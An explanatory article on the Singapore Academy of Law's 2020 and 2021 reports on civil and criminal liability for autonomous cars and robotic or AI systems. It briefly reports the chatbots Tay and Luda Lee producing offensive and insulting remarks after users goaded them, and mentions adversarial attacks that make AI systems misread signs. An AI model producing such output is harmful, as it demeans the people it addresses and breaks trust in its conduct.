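# The Singapore Academy of Law's reports on liability for robotics and AI

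## The subcommittee and Singapore law before the reports

The Singapore Academy of Law's reports on liability for robotics and AI are two studies of who should be held responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm. The first came out in September 2020 and concerns civil liability for accidents involving autonomous cars, that is, who must compensate an injured person and on what legal ground. The second came out in February 2021 and concerns criminal liability for robotic and AI systems of every kind. The Academy's Law Reform Committee published both reports, and its eleven-member Subcommittee on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence prepared them. The subcommittee mostly set out options for policymakers and made few firm recommendations. Neither report is law or draft legislation.

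### The Academy and its Law Reform Committee

Parliament created the Academy by statute in 1988. It funds itself, publishes court judgments, runs the legal database LawNet, trains lawyers and promotes Singapore law abroad. It had 14,932 members in March 2020, according to its *SAL Annual Report 2019-20* (2020). The Chief Justice presides over its 46-member Senate and the Attorney-General is one of its vice-presidents, so the Academy has close ties to the courts and the government, though it is not part of the legislature.

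The Academy's founding Act makes law reform one of its functions, and the Law Reform Committee carries it out. The committee recommends legislation to the authorities and proposes amendments to bills already before Parliament. It cannot make law, and no minister has to act on its advice. In *Law Reform in Practice*, the Academy's chief executive, Yeong (2026), counted more than 70 reports over the committee's life and wrote that Parliament had adopted the recommendations of about 40% of them. The quickest adoption took three months. The adoption rate is respectable for an advisory body, but it is a poor measure of a report that recommends little, since such a report gives Parliament little to adopt.

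The Academy's Executive Board appoints the committee's members, who are private practitioners, academics and lawyers from the courts and government. A serving Supreme Court judge has always chaired it. Judith Prakash was chair from February 2002 to March 2024, throughout the work on robotics and AI, and Justice Audrey Lim succeeded her. Justice Kannan Ramesh and Charles Lim Aeng Cheng co-chaired the subcommittee. Some accounts misidentify the committee's chair, including a university notice about the first liability report, Chen (2020), in *SAL Law Reform Committee Report*, which lists them as co-chairs of "the committee".

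### The eleven members

Ramesh was a High Court judge in 2020. According to the Singapore Academy of Law's *Legal Research and Publications Committee* page, he later chaired that committee, and Prakash sat on it as the chair for law reform. CDOTrends' *Determining Liability When AI, Robots Cause Accidents* describes Ramesh's co-chair, Lim, only as a lawyer. The reports list the other nine members without their posts: Chen Siyuan, Desmond Chew, Josh Lee Kok Thong, Gilbert Leong, Beverly Lim, Sampson Lim, Ronald Wong Jian Jie, Yvonne Tan Peck Hong and Yeong Zee Kin.

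Chen was an associate professor at Singapore Management University, where he led a research project on autonomous vehicles. He also did much of the work on the civil liability report, *Attribution of civil liability for accidents involving automated cars* (2020), which the university's library credits to him and two other members, Sampson Lim and Beverly Lim. Wong was a director of the law firm Covenant Chambers and helped write an earlier report in the series, on ethical principles.

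Yeong, one of the eleven people behind the reports, was assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency for the digital economy, and deputy commissioner of the Personal Data Protection Commission. There he led the work on the Model AI Governance Framework, the government's voluntary guidance for companies that deploy AI, according to DealStreetAsia's *Yeong Zee Kin*. He has been chief executive of the Academy, which published the reports, since April 2023. The Singapore Academy of Law (2023) announced his appointment that February.

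Lee also worked in government. By September 2021 he was a legal policy manager for AI governance at the same digital economy agency, according to Chua and Lin's *Conversations with Josh Lee* (2021). Before that he had been an assistant director for legal policy at the Ministry of Law, according to IAPP's *Josh Lee Kok Thong*. The published biographies do not date his move between the two jobs, so his exact post in 2020 is uncertain. In mid-2022 he became managing director for the Asia-Pacific at the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection and technology policy.

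Simon Constantine, the Academy's deputy research director, edited the reports.

A sitting judge chaired the subcommittee, and its members included a senior data regulator. They knew government policy from within and in places built on it. For example, the ethics report takes its definition of AI from the framework whose development Yeong had led.

### A series of four reports

The two liability reports belong to a series, *Impact of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence on the Law*, which the committee began with two other reports in July 2020. All four share a preface on whether existing law remains suitable as machines take over decisions that people used to make. In it, the committee said it was not offering a comprehensive solution but hoped to prompt "systematic thought and debate" among policymakers, industry, lawyers and the public. On its web page for the series, the Singapore Academy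 of Law describes this as the primary aim but adds that the subcommittee identified specific reforms in certain areas.

The first of the July reports, the Singapore Academy of Law's *Applying Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Reform* (2020), covers eight principles on which the subcommittee saw an emerging international consensus, including transparency, accountability, safety and respect for values and culture. The subcommittee described the difficulties lawmakers would face in turning each principle into rules, but recommended no particular reform.

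The Singapore Academy of Law's other July report, *Rethinking Database Rights and Data Ownership in an AI World* (2020), was firmer. The subcommittee advised against a new intellectual property right in databases, partly because the European Union's version had done little to encourage investment. It also advised against treating data as property that a person can own, but recommended that Parliament extend copyright to computer-generated works, following the British model.

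The members were willing to recommend legislation where they thought it was justified, so their restraint in the two liability reports looks like a choice about those subjects rather than a rule of the series.

### What an injured person had to prove

Singapore's law on road accidents was based on fault and backed by insurance. The rules on fault come from the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case. If a driver looks down at a phone, misses a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg, the pedestrian can sue in **negligence**, which is liability for failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. She has to prove that the driver owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, and that the breach caused her injury.

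Insurance matters because the driver may be unable to pay damages. Under the Motor Vehicles (Third-Party Risks and Compensation) Act, nobody may use a motor vehicle on the road without cover for death or bodily injury to other people. But the policy covers the insured person's liability, so if the driver was not at fault and disputes the claim, the insurer ordinarily has nothing to pay. Compulsory insurance therefore makes it likely that a successful claimant will be paid, but it does not help a claimant establish liability.

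These rules work tolerably well when a person is driving. When software is driving, an injured pedestrian may have to claim against the company that made the car instead of the person in it. **Product liability** is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product, as when a badly welded brake pedal snaps and the car hits someone. Singapore had no general product liability statute in 2020. A buyer could sue the seller in contract, but a pedestrian, who had no contract with the seller or the maker, would usually have to sue the maker in negligence and prove carelessness in the design or manufacture.

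Other legal systems have relaxed that requirement in two ways, which are easy to confuse because neither makes the victim prove carelessness. Under **strict liability**, a defendant who took reasonable care is still liable. A maker that carefully inspected every weld must still pay if one fails and someone is hurt. As the subcommittee used the term in 2020, however, the victim must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the accident. Under **no-fault liability**, she doesn't have to prove either. If she shows that a car hit her and broke her leg, she receives compensation even if the brakes were sound and everybody was careful.

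Strict liability and no-fault schemes differ greatly for self-driving cars. Under strict liability, a claimant may need an expert to find the flaw in the software, which a no-fault scheme does not require.

### The fault element in criminal law

A civil court decides who pays for harm, while a criminal court decides whether to punish someone for it. To secure a conviction, the prosecution must generally prove both a harmful act and a **fault element**, the state of mind that the offence requires. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021) lists intention, wilfulness, knowledge, rashness and negligence as the possible fault elements, and notes that strict liability offences are the exception because they require none.

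Negligence therefore appears in both civil and criminal law. Under section 26F of the Penal Code, Singapore's main criminal statute, a person is negligent if he does something a reasonable person would not do, or fails to do something a reasonable person would. This is close to the civil definition. Section 304A makes it a crime to cause death by a rash or negligent act. A crane operator who carelessly swings a load into a passer-by and kills him can commit this offence without meaning to harm anyone. Section 338 covers grievous hurt in the same way.

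These offences existed before the subcommittee began writing, and they presuppose a human being or a company whose conduct a court can measure against a standard. The government-appointed Penal Code Review Committee had already identified this as a difficulty, and in 2018 it drafted two possible offences concerning harmful computer programs as a starting point for discussion.

### Levels of automation

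How far the older law applies depends on how much of the driving the car does. Engineers describe this with the **SAE levels**, a scale from 0 to 5 named after the standards body SAE International.

| Level | Who does the driving | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human, throughout | A car that only sounds a warning when it drifts out of its lane |
| 1 | The human, with help on either steering or speed | Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front |
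| 2 | The car steers and sets the speed, while the human watches the road | Combined lane-centring and cruise control on a motorway |
| 3 | The car, in certain conditions; the human must take over when the car signals | A traffic-jam system that lets the person behind the wheel read until an alert sounds |
| 4 | The car, in certain conditions, with no need for a human to take over | A driverless taxi that keeps to one district |
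| 5 | The car, wherever a human could drive | A car with no steering wheel that can take any road |

The 2020 report covers levels 3 to 5. Up to level 2, a person is supposed to watch the road at all times, and a court can ask in the ordinary way whether that person was careful. That question is harder to answer at level 3, because the manufacturer allows the person to look away but the person must be ready to take over again. At levels 4 and 5, there may be nobody in the car who could have intervened.

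### The 2017 amendments and trial rules

Before the subcommittee reported, Singapore had legislated for autonomous vehicles, but only for road trials. In February 2017 Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act, which had been written for vehicles with human drivers. The amendments let the transport minister make rules for trials of autonomous vehicles and, for those trials, relax provisions that a driverless vehicle could not satisfy. Parliament intended this "regulatory sandbox" to last five years, so that officials could learn from the trials before settling on permanent legislation.

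The Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules followed in August 2017. In their original form, they required anyone running a trial on public roads to get authorisation from the Land Transport Authority, the agency in charge of roads and vehicles, which could attach conditions. The test vehicle had to carry a data recorder so that investigators could later establish what it had been doing and whether it had been driving itself. The company running the trial had to hold liability insurance or deposit at least S$1.5 million with the authority as security.

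The insurance rule is the part of the 2017 scheme closest to the subject of the later reports. Like an ordinary motor policy, it secured money for victims but did not settle questions of liability. Neither Parliament nor the minister specified who would be liable if a test vehicle injured somebody, or what the victim would have to prove. The common law, in practice negligence, continued to govern both questions.

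That approach was defensible for a few dozen supervised test vehicles. One identifiable company runs each trial, and the authority has vetted it. The company also has good reason to settle a claim quickly. Once cars are on general sale, the owner, the manufacturer, the software developer and the parts suppliers may each blame the others. Charles Lim, speaking in his personal capacity at a webinar reported by CDOTrends, said that the system's code, its training data and the surroundings in which it operates could all be factors at once. A bug introduced by a recent software update, or something a human did just before the crash, might also be the cause. He warned that reconstructing what happened well enough to prove a case in court could be complex and costly.

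## The 2020 report on civil liability for autonomous cars

The first of the two liability reports came out on 21 September 2020, according to Chen, and is 68 pages long. It covers cars at SAE levels 3 to 5 that injure or kill someone on a public road. The subcommittee stated that it made no firm recommendations. The Singapore Academy of Law says on its project page that the committee hoped to help policymakers find a scheme that would encourage innovation and bring autonomous cars into general use, while giving injured people effective redress. Much of the report concerns how far pursuing one of those aims would hinder the other.

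Chapter 5 compares negligence, product liability and no-fault liability as ways of deciding who pays for an accident. To see how they differ, suppose that a level 4 car is carrying a passenger through a housing estate in the rain. The night before, its maker sent it a software update over the mobile network. A woman with a large umbrella steps onto a zebra crossing. The car fails to brake and hits her, breaking her leg. The passenger is reading and has no controls to use. The possible defendants include the carmaker, the importer, the software developer, the supplier of a sensor and the car's owner.

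### Negligence

The pedestrian must first show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. Singapore courts decide this with the *Spandeck* test, which the Court of Appeal laid down in 2007. The threshold question is whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. The court then asks whether the parties were close enough, physically, in their circumstances or through a chain of cause and effect, for a duty to arise, and finally whether any policy reason weighs against one. A carmaker can hardly deny that its cars will meet pedestrians, so she should have little trouble showing that it owed her a duty. A firm that supplied map data or labelled training images has more room to argue that it owed her no duty.

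Breach is much harder to prove. The court has to compare what the maker did with what a reasonable maker would have done. According to CMS Law-Now (2020), an international law firm's bulletin that summarised the report, industry standards would help to define what is reasonable. If the update made the car safer overall but slightly worse at recognising people under umbrellas, whether it was careless to release it would depend on how many wet-weather scenes a reasonable maker would have tested and what error rate it would have tolerated. A court will find little guidance on either in an industry that is still working out its own practice.

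The standard of care is unsettled, and two Singapore legal academics disagree about how makers should meet it. Hannah YeeFen Lim, in her 2018 book *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law*, argued that makers should use more sensors of different kinds, more detailed maps and more training data. Seng (2019), in *Book Review*, replied that extra devices also add noise and make it harder to combine the data. In his example, a car's second lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, detects an object it cannot classify, while the main lidar and the map show an empty road. The car could drive on, slow down, stop or call for human help, and each choice has its own risks. A claimant will struggle to prove that a maker was careless to leave out a second lidar if specialists disagree about whether it makes a car safer.

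The claimant also has to find out what went wrong. Self-driving cars have overlapping detection and safety functions so that one can catch what another misses. When a car hits someone anyway, investigators must work out why all of them failed, which CMS Law-Now describes as complicated and costly. At level 3, they must also establish how much control the person behind the wheel had and whether that person was taking proper care.

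When a car uses machine learning, there may be no faulty line of code to find. Its behaviour comes from millions of numerical settings adjusted during training, and even the engineers may be unable to explain why it did not brake. In paragraph 1.14, the subcommittee said that people should not lightly accept unexplainability. That view favours the claimant, because a maker who could use the system's unexplainability as a defence would benefit from having built it that way. But a court would still need a rule for cases where the maker honestly cannot explain the car's behaviour. For example, it could require the maker to prove that it was not careless.

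Charles Lim raised a related difficulty at the TechLaw.Fest webinar. Tech Wire Asia's *Who is liable when robotics, AI cause accidents?* reports the example of a car that meets an obstacle its AI has never learned to avoid. The AI provider might be at fault, or somebody else might have failed to train the system on that obstacle. Perhaps neither was careless, because no maker can train a car on everything it will meet. If so, a negligence claim by someone the car hit would fail.

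Claimants who cannot explain an accident sometimes rely on the rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a court may infer carelessness from the fall alone. The claimant must not know the cause, the defendant must have had control of the thing, and the accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without carelessness. The subcommittee thought that the rule would probably not help in a case like the pedestrian's. Control can be disputed when one company built the car, another wrote the driving software and the owner was responsible for maintenance. It is also hard to say what ordinarily happens with such new technology, and even careful engineers release software with undiscovered faults.

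### Product liability

Singapore had no general product liability statute, so the subcommittee looked to other countries' laws for models. How much such a statute helps a claimant depends on what counts as a defect.

American courts use two tests for whether a product is defective. Under the **consumer expectations test**, it is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for a bottle that explodes in the hand, but ordinary consumers have less settled expectations of a self-driving car. Some may expect it never to hit anyone on a zebra crossing, while others may expect only that it will hit people there less often than a human driver would.

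Under the **risk-utility test**, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced the foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative, and its failure to do so left the product unreasonably dangerous. The obvious alternative for the pedestrian to propose is the software the car was running the day before. It would help her case if her expert could show that the old version would have braked. The maker will answer that the old version was worse at junctions or in tunnels, and the court must then weigh the accidents each version would cause. This is close to the negligence question of whether a reasonable maker would have released the update. The pedestrian also needs access to both versions of the software and an expert who can test them.

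The European Union's product liability directive of 1985 made producers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, but gave them a "development risks defence" if scientific and technical knowledge at the time they put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence suits software makers because practicable testing may miss a fault that appears only with a certain umbrella in a certain light. A court again needs experts to establish what was knowable at the time. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Civil Liability for Accidents Involving Autonomous Cars* (2020), a one-page guide to the report, lists the availability of this defence among the questions that lawmakers must settle.

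### The argument over strict liability

There are three main arguments for strict liability for these cars. The first is deterrence. The maker designs the car, tests it and decides when to update it, so it is best able to prevent accidents, and it will try harder if it has to pay for them. The second is that the maker can spread the cost of a pedestrian's broken leg over every car it sells, while the pedestrian would bear it alone. The third is that a company which profits from a risky technology should, in fairness, answer for the injuries it causes. The Council of the EU (2024) appeals to fairness in the preamble to Europe's revised directive, which refers to the "fair apportionment of risk inherent in modern technological production".

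Hannah YeeFen Lim took the strongest position, arguing that only strict liability would protect the public. Her argument is persuasive if negligence claims against software makers nearly always fail for lack of proof, because negligence law would then give makers little reason to be careful and their victims little chance of compensation. Seng regretted that her book left out insurance and said little about the developers who integrate the sensors, maps and safety systems, as distinct from the car's manufacturer.

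The subcommittee raised three objections to strict liability. First, insurers have little claims history to price the risk with, so they may charge manufacturers high premiums or refuse to cover them. Second, this could lead manufacturers to delay new features or avoid a small market such as Singapore. Third, Parliament would have to replace rules that judges, insurers and lawyers already know how to use.

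The transition argument is the strongest, because the cost is certain and immediate. The argument about innovation is a prediction, and the opposite could happen, because people may be more willing to ride in driverless cars and share the road with them if they know the maker will pay when one goes wrong. The insurance argument will weaken as more driverless cars take to the road and insurers learn how much the cars cost them.

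### No-fault compensation

Under a no-fault scheme, a fund would pay the pedestrian regardless of why the car hit her. The Singapore Academy of Law says such schemes are simple and raise public confidence in self-driving cars. It adds that the money can still be recovered afterwards from whoever is found to be at fault.

Carmakers are the natural candidates to pay into the fund, but most are based outside Singapore. CMS Law-Now gives their likely resistance to compulsory contributions as a reason why the scheme would not suit the country. This obstacle seems surmountable, because every car has to be registered before it can use the road, and the government could charge the importer a levy at that point. The levy would raise the price of the car, so buyers would bear part of it.

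A more serious objection is that a common fund gives makers less financial reason to invest in safety. Suppose ten makers each contribute S$1 million a year, and the fund pays out S$10 million to victims. If one careless maker causes half of the injuries, it has done S$5 million of harm for a S$1 million contribution, and the other nine cover the remaining S$4 million. A maker that spends heavily on testing pays no less than the others. The fund could set contributions by each maker's accident record, but that takes years of data and does little about a newcomer with a bad product. It could also sue the careless maker, but it would then have to prove negligence or a defect, with the same difficulties the pedestrian would have faced. Otherwise the regulator has to keep careless makers out, which CMS Law-Now calls an onerous burden.

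### Britain's insurer-pays Act

The United Kingdom chose a system between negligence and a no-fault fund. Under its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated car must compensate people injured when the car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the maker. In Britain, the pedestrian would claim from the car's insurer and not need to know anything about the update. If she had stepped out carelessly, the insurer could reduce her damages for contributory negligence, as in an ordinary claim.

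The subcommittee criticised this model, which has clear weaknesses. The Act postpones the question of the maker's liability without making it easier to answer. An insurer that sues the carmaker still has to prove negligence or a defect under the older law. If it cannot, the maker of a bad update might pay nothing, while the insurer bears the cost and passes it on to owners through their premiums.

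Liability under the Act also depends on whether the car was "driving itself", which may be disputed at level 3, where control can pass between car and human within seconds of a crash. The dispute may not affect the pedestrian, because the same insurer would normally cover the human driver as well. But it matters greatly to a person hurt in the driving seat, who cannot claim against the insurer for his own careless driving.

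The treatment of software updates is also awkward. The insurer may refuse or limit an owner's own claim if he failed to install an update that he knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety. It may also recover from him what it paid to other victims. This gives owners a reason to keep their cars up to date, but it rests on the assumption that updates make cars safer. In the pedestrian's case, the update caused the injury, and she would not have been hurt if the owner had put off installing it.

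A motor policy can attach to a driver, covering what certain people do at the wheel, or to a vehicle, covering what the car does whoever is driving. British motor insurance has traditionally centred on drivers, so the 2018 Act had to provide for cases where there is no driver. A vehicle-based scheme would be close to existing practice in Singapore, where owners buy cover for a particular car. Parliament would still have to add a liability for the insurer to cover, because the compulsory policy pays only when somebody is liable.

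In footnote 164, the subcommittee saw a stronger case for compensation by default where fleets of cars are involved. This makes sense because a fleet company is easy to identify and usually better able to pay than a private owner. It also chooses the technology, can bargain with the supplier over who bears the cost of a bad update, and can spread the cost of accidents over thousands of fares. This view has held up well, since the early driverless services have mostly been fleets, and lawyers whom the Singapore Academy of Law (2026) convened largely favoured making the fleet operator pay victims first.

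### The conclusion and its reception

The subcommittee ultimately preferred to keep negligence law. It thought lawmakers could borrow useful features from product liability and no-fault schemes, and might eventually build a regime specific to Singapore. It did not draft such a regime or choose which features to borrow.

This cautious conclusion is somewhat uncomfortable after so much discussion of how hard negligence would be to prove. It makes sense during road trials, when a legislature could wait and learn from other countries' mistakes. It is harder to defend once self-driving cars are common, because injured people would bear the consequences of the delay. CMS Law-Now also distinguished between the present and the future. The firm read the report as finding negligence "most preferable", but thought features of the other regimes remained open for discussion in an "end state" of fully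 autonomous vehicles.

The technology press paid more attention to the gap in the law. CDOTrends reported that panellists at TechLaw.Fest thought Singapore's laws could not effectively assign liability for accidents involving AI and robots. Tech Wire Asia overstated the problem by writing that Singapore had no system of law for such liability. The pedestrian could sue in negligence on the day of the accident, although she would have difficulty proving her claim.

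### What Europe has changed since

The subcommittee's doubts about product liability concerned the rules as of 2020, and the European Union has since revised its own. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, according to a European Parliament summary. A maker that still controls a car's software can no longer escape liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after the sale. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The development risks defence remains, although member states may remove it in some circumstances.

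These changes would help the pedestrian with the problems that made product liability unattractive in 2020. She would still have to prove damage, and a court would still have to find, or presume, a defect and a causal link. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* calls this "no fault-based liability", but in the subcommittee's terms it is strict liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date, so it will take some time to learn how readily courts presume a defect in a car's software.

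The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have been the closer model for a country that intends to keep negligence law, but the Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, amid renewed calls for legislation. Later in October 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers had split over whether to bring such rules back.

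## The 2021 report on criminal liability for robotics and AI

The subcommittee's February 2021 report dealt with criminal liability for every kind of **RAI system**, its term for a robotic or AI system that can act wholly or partly on its own. Its earlier work on liability had covered compensation for accidents involving self-driving cars. The 2021 report listed a range of incidents. A self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and fraudsters had used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and trick an employee into transferring €220,000. In Singapore, a metro train in automatic mode had run into a stationary one in 2017, injuring 38 people, and investigators had found no human error.

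According to the Singapore Academy of Law's report, whether anyone should be punished for harm caused by a robot or AI system, and who, depends broadly on the severity and risk of the harm, the system's level of automation, and the degree of human oversight over its decisions. Severity mostly affects whether criminal law is appropriate. Few people would want to prosecute anyone if a robot scratched a table, but they might if it dropped a steel beam into a street. Automation and oversight help to identify the person or company to prosecute.

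### The user-in-charge

The subcommittee reduced several engineering scales, including the SAE levels, to three categories, which are manual operation, partial automation and full automation. Partial automation still involves a **user-in-charge**, a human who controls the RAI system, approves its actions, oversees it or has a duty to intervene. Examples include a surgeon who approves each cut that a robot proposes, and a guard who watches a patrol robot on a screen and must stop it if it gets too close to a child.

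A fully automated system may have no human operator to hold responsible for harm. A cleaning robot, for example, can plan and follow its own route, while its owner only marks the rooms it must avoid. If it trips someone, investigators have to look to the maker, the software developer or a parts supplier. The subcommittee expected responsibility to shift from users to the companies behind the systems as automation increased.

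It is not always obvious whether someone is still in charge of a machine. Lawmakers may have to specify who the user-in-charge is, what that person must do, and when the machine is acting so independently that the person is no longer answerable for it. Without such rules, an employee who watches twenty robots at once could be prosecuted for missing something that nobody in that job would have noticed.

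### Intentional harm

Singapore's existing law covers many of the ways a person might deliberately use a machine to hurt someone. Section 4 of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to have a computer perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data, with intent to commit certain further crimes. This would probably cover a hacker who alters a robot's software so that it injures people. Sections 324 and 326 of the Penal Code, on causing hurt with dangerous weapons or means, should cover someone who programs a drone to shoot at a victim.

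Parliament had also legislated against one kind of misuse. Since October 2019, section 8 of the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act has made it a crime to make or alter a bot, meaning a program that runs automated tasks, with the intention of spreading a false statement of fact in Singapore. The penalties are higher if the falsehood could, for example, sway an election or stir up hatred. A developer does not commit the offence if his chatbot invents falsehoods that he never intended, and the section does not cover bots that harass people without stating anything false. The subcommittee knew of no case of the authorities using the Act against bots.

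The clearest gap concerns machines' sensors. If a man shines a bright lamp into the cameras of a rival's warehouse robots, he has not gained access to any program or data, so section 4 does not seem to apply. If he means to injure or frighten the workers, he may be guilty of using criminal force under section 350 of the Penal Code, but the maximum penalty is only three months in prison and a S$1,500 fine. If he only wants the rival to miss its deliveries and lose money, that offence may not apply either, because it concerns injury, fear and annoyance. It is also unclear whether the Computer Misuse Act covers adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters a picture or road sign so that an AI system misreads it.

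The subcommittee recommended reviewing existing laws to find and fill such gaps, starting from the risks RAI systems pose. It also saw a case for new offences for particular kinds of misuse. These proposals are modest, and *Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems*, a two-page official guide from the Singapore Academy of Law, found "little need for wholesale reform" where somebody intends the harm. This seems right, since a prosecutor can prove the lamp-carrier's intention in the usual ways, and the only difficulty is that Parliament did not have robots in mind when it defined the offences.

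### Criminal negligence and the Tay chatbot

If nobody intended the harm, the prosecution will usually have to prove negligence. Sections 304A and 338 of the Penal Code cover negligently causing death or grievous hurt, and section 287 covers the negligent use of machinery in a way that endangers life or is likely to injure someone, even if no one is hurt. A robot arm is presumably machinery, but a trading program may not be. These offences concern physical danger, so they would not apply to a developer whose careless software shut down a banking system without endangering anyone.

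Even where an offence fits, the prosecution must establish what a reasonable person would have done (the test in section 26F) and prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused fell short of that standard. Courts can draw on many past cases about careless drivers, but with a new kind of machine they may have to set the standard after the event, when it is too late for the accused to follow it. The subcommittee feared that this uncertainty would discourage people from building or using beneficial systems.

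Parliament could reduce the uncertainty by writing precise duties into the law for each sector. It might require the user-in-charge of an autonomous vehicle to take over when a police officer signals the vehicle to stop, or to keep its sensors and software in good order. This would work for cars, whose main hazards are well known, but no legislature could write such duties for every use of AI.

The subcommittee used Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, to illustrate the problem. Tay was supposed to improve by talking to people, but users sent it misogynistic and offensive remarks, and it began to make similar ones. If Tay had caused harm for which someone could be criminally liable, a court would have had to decide what a reasonable company would have done to prevent it. Not releasing Tay would have prevented the harm, but as a legal standard it would rule out any chatbot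 that learns from its users. Microsoft could have had staff monitor Tay constantly, ready to shut it down, but that might have cancelled the benefit of automating the conversation.

The Tech for Good Institute's *Criminalising Offensive Speech Made by AI Chatbots in Singapore*, an article first published in 2022 by the volunteer-run site LawTech.Asia, proposes a standard between those extremes. Developers and deployers would have a duty to ensure that their chatbots were not reasonably likely to make offensive remarks, and courts would judge them by the safeguards available at the time. A company can, for example, filter a chatbot's replies, hire people to provoke it before release and limit what it learns from strangers. Ordinary users who accidentally prompted offensive remarks would not be liable. The proposal gives courts a concrete test, but the article concedes that filters handle context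 poorly, a serious weakness in a region with more than 1,000 languages.

The subcommittee took the black-box problem more seriously than in 2020, when it had said that people should not lightly accept that a system's behaviour cannot be explained. It acknowledged that it may be impossible to work out why a system acted as it did, particularly if the system keeps learning after release. This makes it harder to prove what went wrong, and harder to define negligence, because a reasonable person can only guard against what is foreseeable. The makers of Luda Lee, a South Korean chatbot that insulted disabled and gay people within weeks of its launch, claimed that they could not have prevented the insults.

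That defence should not succeed too easily, because a company may be unable to predict which insult its chatbot will produce and still know that some users will try to teach it insults. The courts must decide how specific the foresight has to be, and much of the practical effect of negligence law on AI depends on their answer. The subcommittee supported research into explainable AI, better records of systems' data and decisions, and standards for testing, which would make careless acts easier to find. It did not expect explainability alone to solve the problem.

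### A death with nobody at fault

Better records will not help if nobody was careless. Suppose an unsupervised robot delivering groceries in a housing estate swerves on a walkway and knocks an elderly man down a flight of steps, killing him. The maker tested the robot properly, the delivery company maintained it, no one tampered with it, and engineers cannot work out why it swerved. No one has committed a negligence offence, but the man's family and the public may still demand that somebody answer for his death. The subcommittee discussed three alternatives to ordinary negligence law, each of which would treat this case differently.

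**Legal personality.** Parliament could make the robot a legal person, as it has done with companies. The state could then prosecute the robot itself without having to find out which part of the software failed or who was responsible for it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status for the most sophisticated robots, and Jacob Turner argued in the book *Robot Rules* (2019) that lawmakers should not dismiss the idea without considering it. Supporters expect a penalty on a robot to affect the people who profit from it, just as a fine on a company hurts its shareholders and managers.

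A delivery robot has no money unless somebody gives it some, and prison would not deter it. If the delivery company has to pay the robot's fine, the court might as well fine the company. If it doesn't, the company can shift the blame to the robot and replace it. The subcommittee shared this worry about shifting responsibility. It thought that criminal law should continue to aim at human behaviour, and it rejected legal personality for robots "at least at the current stage of technological advancement".

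In a footnote, the subcommittee acknowledged that its view might change once machines could weigh the consequences of their actions, and cited surveys that put human-level AI at least two decades away. Forecasts made in 2026 vary widely, and some put it considerably sooner. Its earlier arrival would reopen the question sooner but not settle it, because a court would still need to find something that the machine minded losing.

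In 2018, the Penal Code Review Committee drafted two offences, each carrying up to one year in prison, a fine of up to S$5,000, or both. One, a risk-creation offence, would apply to anyone who makes, alters or uses a computer program so rashly or negligently as to endanger life or be likely to injure someone. It would also cover anyone who knowingly or negligently fails to guard against a probable danger to life from a program under their care. As with dangerous driving, the prosecution would not have to show that anyone was hurt.

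The other offence, failure to stop, would apply when a program does something likely to injure people, or to endanger or annoy the public. Anyone who has the program under their care and knowingly fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm would be guilty. A program is under a person's care if they have lawful authority to use it, stop it or direct how people use it.

The delivery company clearly had the robot under its care. The failure-to-stop offence would fit well if the robot had been swerving at pedestrians all week and the manager had ignored the complaints, but it does not fit a single unexplained swerve that was over in a second. The risk-creation offence does not fit either, because nobody was rash or negligent. The 2018 drafts would extend the law to more people, including makers and developers, and to more kinds of conduct, but would not lead to a conviction for this death.

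The drafts are also vague. The subcommittee noted that they do not settle what counts as negligence or as reasonable steps in a given case. Academic lawyers who compared Singapore's proposals with French and British law objected that "likely" has no defined threshold and that "annoyance to the public" is extremely broad. The latter might cover a delivery robot that plays an irritating jingle. The Penal Code Review Committee had considered legislation premature because no other country had specific rules on criminal liability for AI, and it feared that leading companies would avoid Singapore if the country legislated first.

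Under the Workplace Safety and Health Act, employers must take all reasonably practicable measures to keep their workers safe. Parliament could place a similar duty on a company responsible for an RAI system. Investigators would then examine the company's precautions rather than search for the line of code that caused the man's death, and the prosecution would not need to prove that a particular failing caused the swerve. The prosecution would first have to show a prima facie breach, which means enough evidence to require an answer, such as evidence that the company had no procedure for reviewing near misses. The company would then have to prove that it had taken every reasonably practicable measure.

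To identify the responsible company, the subcommittee looked at each company's resources and three kinds of proximity, which it took from Ella Pyman's work on autonomous vehicles. A company is close to the system if no one else can inspect and repair it. It is close to the user if it designs the machine's controls and warnings. It is close to the task if it can change how the machine operates without anyone else's help, for example by sending a software update.

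All three tests might identify the robot's maker, even though the robot carries the delivery company's name. If the delivery company had written its own control screen, the tests would identify different companies. Parliament could avoid this dispute by requiring one company to accept responsibility before the robot goes into service, as British law reformers had proposed for self-driving cars.

This is the most useful of the three alternatives, because it requires the company best able to prevent similar deaths to explain what precautions it took. A company that did everything practicable would still be acquitted, leaving the family with a civil claim. The approach also places a heavy burden on defendants. The subcommittee thought lawmakers might justify this burden in exceptional cases, where the public strongly wanted accountability and either the risk of serious harm was acute or the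 company had a particular moral duty to prevent it. For robots in workplaces, the subcommittee preferred adapting the existing Act to creating a new scheme.

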